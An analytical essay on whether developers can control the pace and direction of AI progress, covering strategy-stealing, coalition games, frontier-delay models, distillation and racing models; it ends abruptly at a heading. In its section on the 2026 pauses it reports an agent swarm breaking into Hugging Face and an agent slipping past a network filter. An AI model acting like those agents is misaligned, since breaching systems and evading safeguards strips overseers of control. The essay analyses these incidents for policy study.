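# Resource shares and control over the pace and direction of AI development

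## What does keeping a share of influence secure, and what does it leave open?

Several companies and governments are developing advanced AI at the same time. Each developer's share of influence is the fraction it controls of the money, computing hardware, energy, skilled people and political authority needed to shape the future. A developer that keeps up with its rivals can hope to hold its share. Whether it can also slow AI development, or steer it towards some technologies and away from others, is a separate question. The speed of AI progress depends on what all the developers do, and is the same for a developer with a tenth of the world's resources as for one with half.

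In AI safety, the question of shares first came up in connection with unaligned AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. An unaligned system pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and the standard example is an AI whose goal is a far future with a great many paperclips. The question is how much of the future people would lose if some systems like this existed and competed with them for resources.

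### The strategy-stealing assumption

One reassuring answer is that humans lose influence only in proportion to what the unaligned systems hold at the start. Paul Christiano (2019) named the premise behind this answer in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for.

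The word "flexible" matters because people have not yet worked out what they want in the long run, whereas the paperclip AI has. If that AI gets rich by trading shares, people with an AI of their own can trade by the same methods and keep the money until they know what to buy. If it then turns its fortune into paperclip factories, they have no reason to follow. They copy the getting and leave out the spending. (Nobody steals anything. The name comes from a proof in game theory in which one player adopts the other's supposed winning strategy.)

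Christiano opens with an example in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might then hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources end up going to things that humans like.

Christiano did not claim to have shown that the strategy-stealing assumption holds. Wei Dai, a persistent critic in the comments under Christiano's post, complained that "assumption" was a misleading word for what looked more like a goal. Christiano replied that he meant a premise for arguments of the form "if strategy-stealing works, this AI design leads to an acceptable outcome", and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal of making the premise true.

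### Taylor's coalition argument

The mathematics behind the 99% comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action, and a rule divides a total of 1 among the players. The rule may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs in the same way, so no player's position is better than another's. Players form coalitions, and a coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' actions.

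A coalition with 99 of every 100 players can split itself into 99 teams, each the size of the remaining 1% (the minority). Each team independently draws its actions from the same distribution that the minority uses. The game is symmetric between players, so these 100 equal-sized groups with identical policies must all expect the same payoff. Their payoffs add up to at most 1, so the minority expects at most 1/100 and the large coalition at least 99/100.

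The same proof works for the general theorem. For any whole number k, a coalition with at least k/(k+1) of the players can guarantee itself an expected share of at least k/(k+1) of the total if it knows the other side's policy. The coalition doesn't need to be better coordinated than its opponent, because its teams act independently and only have to coordinate internally.

This result is modest. When a commenter said so, Taylor agreed that it gives a majority only its proportional share, and called that unsurprising. Sometimes a majority can't get quite that much. Suppose five players each start with one dollar and pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger colour group pays a dollar into a pot, which the smaller group splits. If two allies pick different colours, the other three do best by splitting two against one, which leaves them with half of the money although they make up 60% of the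 players. Half is exactly what the theorem guarantees them (k = 1).

Minorities have no such guarantee. Taylor proves this with a game in which the players who chose the most popular action receive the whole total. If a majority secretly draws one of a thousand actions at random and all its members play it, each outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the same action. Together, the outsiders can expect less than a thousandth of the total.

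She also raises a practical difficulty with copying, which is that the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation. A strategy that works for the owner of a port is no use inland. A copier therefore has to learn how the other party turns a situation into a plan, and it isn't obvious how to learn that by watching.

Even if all of this can be made to work, the theorem assumes a unit-sum game, in which the payoffs add up to 1 whatever anyone does. That assumption makes the proof short, but it is also a severe restriction, and Wei Dai, for one, disputes that the real contest is unit-sum. Every outcome in the game divides the same total, so if some outcomes leave a richer or safer world to divide than others, the theorem can't distinguish them.

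### Why the size of the whole might hardly matter

On Christiano's account, the long-run outcome depends on how much influence each set of preferences has and on which outcomes are possible at all. He sets aside the size of the whole because he thinks present decisions barely change the range of possible outcomes, unless they cause extinction. Colonizing space sooner would give access to more resources, but human choices shift the date only by decades, which is negligible on an astronomical scale.

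A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. If a thirty-year delay loses the same fraction of the available value as it takes up of that time, the loss is three parts in a billion. One percentage point of influence over the outcome is one part in a hundred, so by this rough estimate it is worth about three million times as much as the thirty years. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, somebody who cares about the long run should worry about who holds influence and hardly care whether the benefits arrive in 2050 or 2080.

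The reasoning also partly applies to the choice of technologies. Whatever physics permits will still be possible later, so a civilization that neglects a useful invention this century can return to it in the next, if the civilization still exists and the people who want the invention still have influence.

So I take the argument to be sound for the person it describes.

 It does not cover everyone.

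Keeping a share of influence over the distant future leaves out people who care about the coming decades. Thirty years is negligible on a cosmic timescale, but it is most of an adult's working life. The speed of AI development affects whether a cure arrives in time for a patient, or whether a labour market changes faster than a fifty-year-old can retrain, and no share of the distant future makes up for those harms. Christiano suggested, as a simplification, counting only people's preferences about the long term. This is fair when the long term is the subject, but it excludes by definition the people for whom speed matters most directly.

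It also leaves out anyone who thinks that speed changes the risk of catastrophe, including people who care only about the long run. Christiano himself makes an exception for extinction, and how much that exception matters depends on how far human choices can change the probability of extinction. If faster development leaves less time to find and repair dangerous faults, and so raises that probability by even one percentage point, the arithmetic above implies that the added risk outweighs any plausible benefit of arriving early. Christiano would count a takeover by unaligned AI differently, as a transfer of influence away from humans, but the effect on a human group is much the same, because the group can hold a steady quarter of everything that humans control while the human total falls towards zero.

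Wei Dai made a related point in his exchange with Christiano. The claim that humans can capture their portion of flexible influence is narrower than the claim that capturing it leads to a good outcome, and he thought that people, himself included, conflated the two. He gave the example of a world in which time is of the essence, where the narrow claim could be true and the broad one false.

### Shares and a common outcome

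*Pace* is how fast the most advanced AI capabilities in the world improve. *Direction* is which technologies get developed, in what order and in which technical form. Both are *collective variables*, meaning they have one value for everyone and depend on what all groups do. The amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is another example, since countries with very different shares of world income all have the same atmosphere.

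A group's payoff can then be written as

U = s × V(x)

where s is the group's share, x is the collective variable, and V(x) is the value of the common outcome that x produces. The group's own conduct affects s directly. It affects x only as one contribution among many. Strategy-stealing is a method for protecting s.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A group holds 25% of the world's resources and influence whether AI development is slow or fast. The slow world is worth 100 if all goes well and carries a 5% chance of total loss. The fast world is richer, at 110, and carries a 30% chance of total loss. The group expects:

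- in the slow world, 0.25 × 0.95 × 100 = 23.75
- in the fast world, 0.25 × 0.70 × 110 = 19.25

If the group copies its rivals perfectly, it keeps its 25% share whether they race or go slowly, but copying doesn't determine which they do. The group gets 19.25 if they race and 23.75 if they go slowly, so it is about 19% worse off when they race.

By the same numbers, a 20.3% share in the slow world is worth as much to the group as a 25% share in the fast one. If anyone could offer the slower pace in exchange for share, the group could give up as much as 4.7 percentage points without being worse off.

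Much depends on the risk figures, because if the chance of loss in the fast world is below about 13.6%, that world is the better one, and a group that wants to speed things up has the same difficulty in reverse. The formula also makes two simplifications that a real group might reject, though neither creates the gap. It treats a doubled share as twice as good, and it gives all groups the same V, although groups may disagree about whether an outcome is a triumph or a disaster.

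The formula can also be applied to Christiano's long-term view, in which the fast world's extra wealth is temporary and doesn't count, so both worlds are worth 100 if they survive. The chances of total loss are unchanged, so the group now expects 23.75 in the slow world and 17.5 in the fast one. Pace matters more under the long-term view here because it affects the risk of total loss. The case for ignoring pace holds only if pace does not affect that risk.

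Even the assumption of a constant 25% is optimistic. Suppose the world consists of four groups of equal size. If three of them act independently and all follow the same policy, the fourth can copy it and, by symmetry, expect a quarter. If the three act as a bloc, the fourth may be able to guarantee itself very little, as Taylor's game with the thousand actions shows for a minority facing a majority.

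### The same gap with aligned AI

The two-worlds example doesn't require an unaligned machine, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the common outcome without one. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, much of the pressure to serve people fades. This can happen even while each AI system does what its operators specified, so the paper regards methods for aligning individual systems as "not sufficient". Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't. A country that forgoes the economic benefits of AI to keep its institutions answerable may find that the strongest economies belong to the states with the most disempowered populations. The pace of AI development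 makes these problems harder to address, since regulators may not be able to adapt fast enough.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. Humanity has no central authority to exercise that capacity, and can lose it as delegations accumulate, even if each is reasonable for whoever made it.

The essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* disputes how far the loss would go. It argues that if AI systems are aligned, people who own capital keep it, and their AIs can invest it for them. Wages disappear, but the income that replaces them goes to human owners, so the human share of the economy need not shrink. Power then becomes extremely concentrated among humans, which is a different problem. The essay rates the disempowerment of *all* humans, with alignment solved, as roughly a tenth as likely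 as either such concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

This is a strong reply about shares. Kulveit and colleagues give little reason why aligned machines would end up owning the capital, though they cite Beren Millidge's historical warning that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The reply needs a different argument about the common outcome. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that the leaders of a few states and companies will avoid ruinous competition because they are few, meet repeatedly and would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. That may be right, but the leaders' holdings alone would not ensure that they coordinate.

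Accounts of gradual disempowerment also tend to assume that technological progress will continue uninterrupted, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out. If societies could jointly decide to interrupt that progress, they would have more time to notice disempowerment and correct it.

Christiano never presented copying as the most that a majority can do. People with 99% of the resources can stop the remaining 1%, for instance by acting together to shut the unaligned systems down, instead of splitting into 99 imitators of it. A majority can also control the pace of development. In the world of four equal groups, three that prefer slow development hold 75% between them, and could impose it on the fourth if they could check and enforce a common limit. Each of the three would still have its 25%, and none could have slowed the whole world's development alone.

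## How much does the frontier slow when one group holds back?

A majority that acts together can slow AI development for everyone, but a single group that slows down by itself usually has much less effect. The size of that effect depends on how the work of separate groups combines to advance the *frontier*, the most capable AI systems at a given time, whoever owns them.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) describes three ways in which individual contributions can determine the supply of a good that everyone enjoys, whoever pays for it. For some goods, the sum of the contributions counts. A tonne of carbon emissions cut in Chile does as much as a tonne cut in Norway. For others, only the weakest contribution counts. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along his own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest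 one. For a third group, only the best contribution counts. When a city defends itself against a missile, one hit is enough to stop it, however many batteries miss.

People disagree about whether faster AI development is good, but the calculation is the same either way. Progress in AI research depends partly on the sum of all developers' efforts and partly on the best single effort. Developers draw on a common stock of methods and trained people, which grows with everyone's work, but the frontier at any moment is whatever the best developer has built.

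### Pace as a sum of efforts

Suppose that pace is proportional to the world's total research effort raised to the power 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. Doubling the effort then raises the pace by only 41%. An exponent below 1 allows for duplicated work, since laboratories often run much the same experiments.

Suppose a group with 20% of the total effort stops entirely. If pace scales with the square root of effort, it falls by about 11%, because the remaining effort is 80% of the old total and the square root of 0.8 is 0.894. Pace would fall by about 5% if the group had 10% of the effort. Groups with three-quarters of all the effort would have to stop to halve the pace.

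Temporary stops have a correspondingly smaller effect. If the group with 20% of resources stops for six weeks and then resumes, the frontier ends up between four and five days behind where it would have been.

Even this assumes that the effort disappears, when other developers could hire the researchers and buy the chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Amazon expects to fall short of its customers' demand for computing power both this year and next, so a chip that doesn't go to China is sold to someone else, usually an American buyer. A chip that a cautious developer declines to buy would sell just as easily. If rivals pick up half of what the group with 20% gives up, the pace falls by 5% instead of 11%. The group could prevent this by keeping its chips idle, but that would be very expensive.

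The same group can add far more than it can take away, because it can withdraw only its own contribution and has no such limit on what it can add. If it multiplies its effort by five, the world's total rises to 180% of its previous level and the pace increases by 34%. If it multiplies its effort by ten, the pace increases by 67%.

### Pace as the leader's progress

In the best-effort case, the leader alone sets the frontier. Suppose its rivals progress at the same speed whatever the leader does. The leader is L months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for P months.

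If the leader is L months ahead of its rival and pauses for P months, the frontier stands still until the leader resumes or the rival catches up. If the leader resumes first, everything it would have built arrives P months late. If the rival catches up first, it does so after L months and advances the frontier from there. The delay is therefore the smaller of P and L.

If a group with a three-month lead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by six weeks and loses half its lead. If it pauses for six months, it delays the frontier by only three months and resumes work three months behind the new leader. A pause by a follower doesn't delay the frontier unless that follower was about to take the lead.

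Each pause also uses up part of a developer's lead. After two six-week pauses, a three-month lead is gone, and a third pause has no effect on the frontier's pace unless the developer has pulled ahead again.

Several developers who pause together can delay the frontier for longer than one that pauses alone, because the delay depends on their lead over the nearest developer outside the group. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, one American company can delay the frontier by a few months at most by itself, and all of them together can delay it by 6 to 12 months.

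The two models differ widely on long pauses by large groups. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. If computing power stands for effort and nobody else counts, the Americans account for 94% of the total effort. If the American laboratories all stopped for two years, the frontier would lose about 18 months of progress in the sum model. In the leader model, it would lose seven months, the length of their lead. The two models nearly agree on a stop by the Chinese laboratories, which would slow the frontier by 3% in the sum model and not at all in the leader model.

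In the leader model, the asymmetry between speeding up and slowing down is also greater. A single developer can push the frontier forward, but slowing it requires every developer within reach of it to hold back. If ten developers are each 90% likely to hold back, and decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%.

The exception is a supplier that alone makes an input production needs, which can slow everybody else, as on Hirshleifer's island with the dikes. 80,000 Hours explains that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of export controls. An AI developer is seldom in ASML's position, because its rivals make much the same product.

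### Would somebody else have done it?

The leader model assumes that rivals would have made the same advances anyway. Sociologists have argued about this assumption for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. They thought that once the necessary knowledge exists, the next advance depends little on any particular person.

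Robert Merton, who had studied 264 cases of multiple discovery with Elinor Barber, argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries that seem to be one scientist's work would have been made by others too, if those others had not dropped their work after reading the first publication. Great scientists were also each involved in many multiple discoveries, so replacing one of them would have taken a large number of lesser scientists.

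Charles Darwin's delay in publishing shows how holding back an idea can postpone it only until someone else reaches it. He described natural selection in an 1844 essay but did not publish it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing the same idea, and the theory became public that summer.

But fourteen years is a long time, and one person's restraint can considerably delay even an inevitable discovery. The lists of multiple discoveries also leave out, by definition, discoveries that only one person made, so they can't show how common those are. Merton's reply about abandoned work is plausible but hard to check, since people rarely publish what they gave up.

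AI developers have sometimes reached similar results within months of each other. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several laboratories followed within months of OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers). Some used several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

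The rival models that followed o1 are weaker evidence of OpenAI's replaceability than they look, because the rivals had already seen o1. They knew that such a model could be built and roughly what it looked like. Their speed measures how quickly others follow once OpenAI has released o1, but not how long they would have needed if OpenAI had never built it.

### Followers who slow down with the leader

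The same examples support the main argument against the leader model. If followers are fast because they learn from the leader, they will slow down when it stops. Progress that followers gain from the leader's work is called a *spillover*. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and slows down when the boat does. Amodei (2026), writing from the leader's side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

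This influence can extend beyond technique to what a company works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said the Chinese developer DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also been looking at nuclear fusion and air taxis.

The most direct channel is *distillation*, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The stronger model answers millions of questions, and the weaker one learns to imitate the answers and, where visible, the steps that led to them.

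In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, asked what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It prefers the word "drafting" for how Chinese laboratories follow American ones, because a cyclist who drafts behind another needs less energy to keep up. Drafting includes distillation, reusing efficiency methods that American laboratories have already proved, buying training data and environments months later at a fraction of the price, reading about promising techniques, and theft. The article concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that the United States could therefore regulate without necessarily waiting for an agreement with China.

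The conclusion rests on three estimates from other organisations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The other two come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think-tank in Washington. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

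IFP's two figures imply that each doubling of computing power corresponds to 3.25 months, since a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings, or 6.5 months at IFP's rate.

This rate explains ChinaTalk's point that American laboratories could give up much of their computing power and lose comparatively little of their lead. Halving it would shorten their 13-month lead by about 3.25 months, and some lead would remain even after distillation. ChinaTalk expects restrictions of this kind to take away "a chunk of the US lead" but not all of it.

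ChinaTalk also considers a rule under which laboratories keep building models but wait longer to release them. Chinese developers would then have older models to learn from, and the true gap might even widen. But ChinaTalk says this isn't pacing, and the frontier would advance as before because it includes unreleased systems.

A complete American stop is harder to assess, and IFP's estimate can be read in two ways. Both readings assume that Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind if they copied nothing, that copying cuts this lag to 6.5 months, and that their own work advances at the frontier's usual speed. If copying always takes 6.5 months off the lag, they catch up with the paused American frontier after 6.5 months. If copying instead always halves the lag that their own work leaves, it contributes less as that lag shrinks, since there is less left to copy. They then advance at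 half speed and need 13 months to catch up.

| Length of the American pause | Gap if copying is worth a fixed 6.5 months | Gap if copying closes half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |
| 13 months | China has overtaken | none |

The second reading fits the mechanism better, because a model gains little from imitating answers it could already produce. But nobody has observed a long American pause, so choosing between the readings is still a judgement. The followers keep advancing on either reading. By these figures, spillovers at most double the delay that the American lead makes possible.

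They also change which measure of the lead belongs in the formula. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). Published estimates usually measure the backward-looking gap, but the length of a useful pause depends on the forward-looking gap, which is longer if the follower slows down.

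### How firm are the estimates?

Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average of gaps ranging from four to 14 months, measured from public release. ChinaTalk adds two months, arguing that American companies often keep their best models internal before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. Other estimates are smaller. The Hindustan Times article puts Chinese AI three to six months behind. Epoch AI separately finds that since January 2026 the best models with openly downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and many of the open models are Chinese.

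The estimates agree less closely after ChinaTalk's own adjustments. Before them, subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to copying from the 13-month lag attributed to computing power leaves 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch AI observed. But if the true gap is nine months and copying shortens it by at least 6.5, then without copying China would be at least 15.5 months behind. That is at least 2.5 months more than computing power accounts for. Better talent or data in the United States could explain the difference, or one of the figures could be wrong.

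The figure for distillation has the weakest support of the three. Epoch AI calls the evidence "patchy", and estimates depend heavily on the test used. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the saving in computing power was several-fold on a science test and many times larger on a mathematics test. Across broader sets of tests, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several-fold but does not close it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, cited in the Hindustan Times article, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which is close to IFP's result. The Chinese developer Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains of its Kimi K3 model and credits a new architecture.

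Spillovers also run from followers to leaders. DeepSeek publishes efficiency methods that American laboratories can adopt, and researchers move both ways. A paused leader could keep learning from its followers, which would help it regain its lead afterwards. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods favours the poorer side by much. Training on a stronger model's outputs, however, clearly does favour the poorer side.

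In the autumn of 2026 American companies began to close that channel, and the outcome should eventually show how much it mattered. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99% less data from its models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

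Some of the effect may already be visible. The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for a flagship model, GLM-5.5. A source told Reuters that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

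However, an American chip rule came into force at almost the same time. Since 19 November it has restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. IFP estimates that this remote access makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing a quarter would put China about 1.3 months further back, with much larger effects on companies that rent most of their computing power. Moonshot, one of those companies, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

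In principle, blocked distillation and lost computing power should slow development at different stages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that blocking distillation first affects post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Lost computing power affects *pretraining*, the large initial run that builds a model's basic abilities. A few missed release dates are too little evidence to tell the two causes apart.

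The channel may not stay closed, either. ChinaTalk points out that American models must still show users the code they write and the tools they call, and Chinese laboratories can train on those without the hidden reasoning. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy.

If the companies do succeed in limiting spillovers, Chinese laboratories would fall further behind, towards 13 months on IFP's figures, and the larger lead would leave room for a longer pause. But the Chinese laboratories' speed would then depend much less on what American companies do, so a pause by those companies would slow them less. This weakens the argument for restraint that spillovers provided. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly wants this independence for his own company. According to AI Under Heaven, he has forbidden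 its AI division to distil other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the original.

### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers did hold back in 2026, which offers a rough test of this question. OpenAI stopped parts of its work twice. In July a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also kept its largest planned run of this sort on hold until 28 August.

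The second stop came after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models. Later that month, according to Reuters, the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

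Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. By Thanksgiving, the newsletter thezvi was also reporting strong reviews of Google's Gemini Neon, and OpenAI itself had released the 6.2 versions of its Astra and Sol models.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

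Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The one piece of supporting evidence is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, which had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that something was moved.

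Whether the company slowed down overall is less clear. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time and chips on post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the slowdown were a sham. In the sum model, how much the frontier slows depends almost entirely on the answer, because effort that moves to another stage of the same company's work still counts toward the total.

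In the leader model, Anthropic's delay slows the frontier by anything from zero to the full length of the delay, depending on whether Anthropic would have been ahead when the delayed model was due. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from many tests, with 65 points against 47 for the best Chinese model. But a reviewer thezvi quotes said that Gemini Neon had solved problems that Fable 5.2 could not. If Google or OpenAI was level with Anthropic, Anthropic's delay may not have slowed the frontier at all.

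Even a full six-week delay would be hard to detect in the data. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, scores rose about 24 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about ten points a year. At that rate, six weeks of progress is just over one point. The uncertainty range for a single model, GPT-5.2, spans about eight points, from 149 to 157. Developers also release models at irregular intervals of weeks or months, so a six-week gap between releases is not unusual.

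The rivals' releases are also weak evidence of how they responded to a pause in September, because a model released on schedule in November is largely the product of work from earlier in the year. The timing of the pauses may also be related to the pace of progress. OpenAI stopped because its most capable models had misbehaved, and models may misbehave in such ways just when capabilities are rising quickly.

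The pace was also changing for other reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October. Tech Trenches reports that METR found progress on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed (estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. A doubling of speed would hide a six-week delay within a few months. The model that Anthropic postponed will come out later still, when the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation have had more time to affect its rivals.

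## Why do groups that would prefer a slower pace keep racing?

If a developer that wants slower AI progress holds back while its rivals continue, it loses some of its share of influence, and it may delay the frontier by only a few weeks or not at all, as with the pauses of 2026. If it matches the fastest rival, it keeps its share but adds to the pace it dislikes. When every developer reasons this way, they all race, even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

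Whether the reasoning for continuing to race is sound depends on how much a developer loses by holding back and how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. Both factors are explicit in models of technology races.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each increase in safety reduces its progress by an equal amount. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

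A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, the most able team usually wins even if the others skip all their precautions. If μ is near 0, the teams hardly differ in ability, so whoever takes the fewest precautions wins.

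Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose every team chooses the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because its own AI would bring it s on average and a rival's only s(1 − e). But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

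s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, whereas it would be 0.5 if both chose complete safety.

If both teams chose complete safety, either could gain by being less careful. Its best reply would be a safety level of about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, and further replies fall to 0.62, then 0.57, approaching 0.5. Once both teams are at 0.5, a team that returns to complete safety by itself wins only one time in eight. Its payoff falls by half, to 0.125, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team usually wins.

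### What the teams know about each other

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take fewer safety precautions than stronger ones. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

When everyone's capability is public, only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level (its chance of avoiding disaster) is s, the runner-up has to go below s − Δ to overtake it, so the runner-up's expected payoff from winning is at most s − Δ. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e), where e measures the enmity between them. The runner-up stops competing when the two payoffs are equal, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival it detests (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80%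 chance of disaster.

For μ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Having fewer teams usually lowers it too, except when μ is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 10 and maximum enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

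Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. Making teams' private knowledge public can raise or lower the risk, depending on the model's other parameters. In the table, it lowers the risk when enmity is 0.5. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, the risk is zero if no team knows any capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public.

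I would not conclude from this that AI developers should be less open with each other. Evaluators and auditors now ask developers to disclose their precautions as well as their capabilities, and the model does not let a team reward a rival for precautions it has seen. The model also assumes that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that no team can stop racing. When the leading companies release models within weeks of each other, coming first by a month is unlikely to win the whole prize. A smaller prize for coming first works like lower enmity, so the actual risk is lower than the model's estimate for e = 1.

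The percentages are illustrations. The more durable result is that teams can reach a dangerously low level of safety without any of them wanting it, through small cuts that each make sense for the team making them.

### Wei Dai's button game

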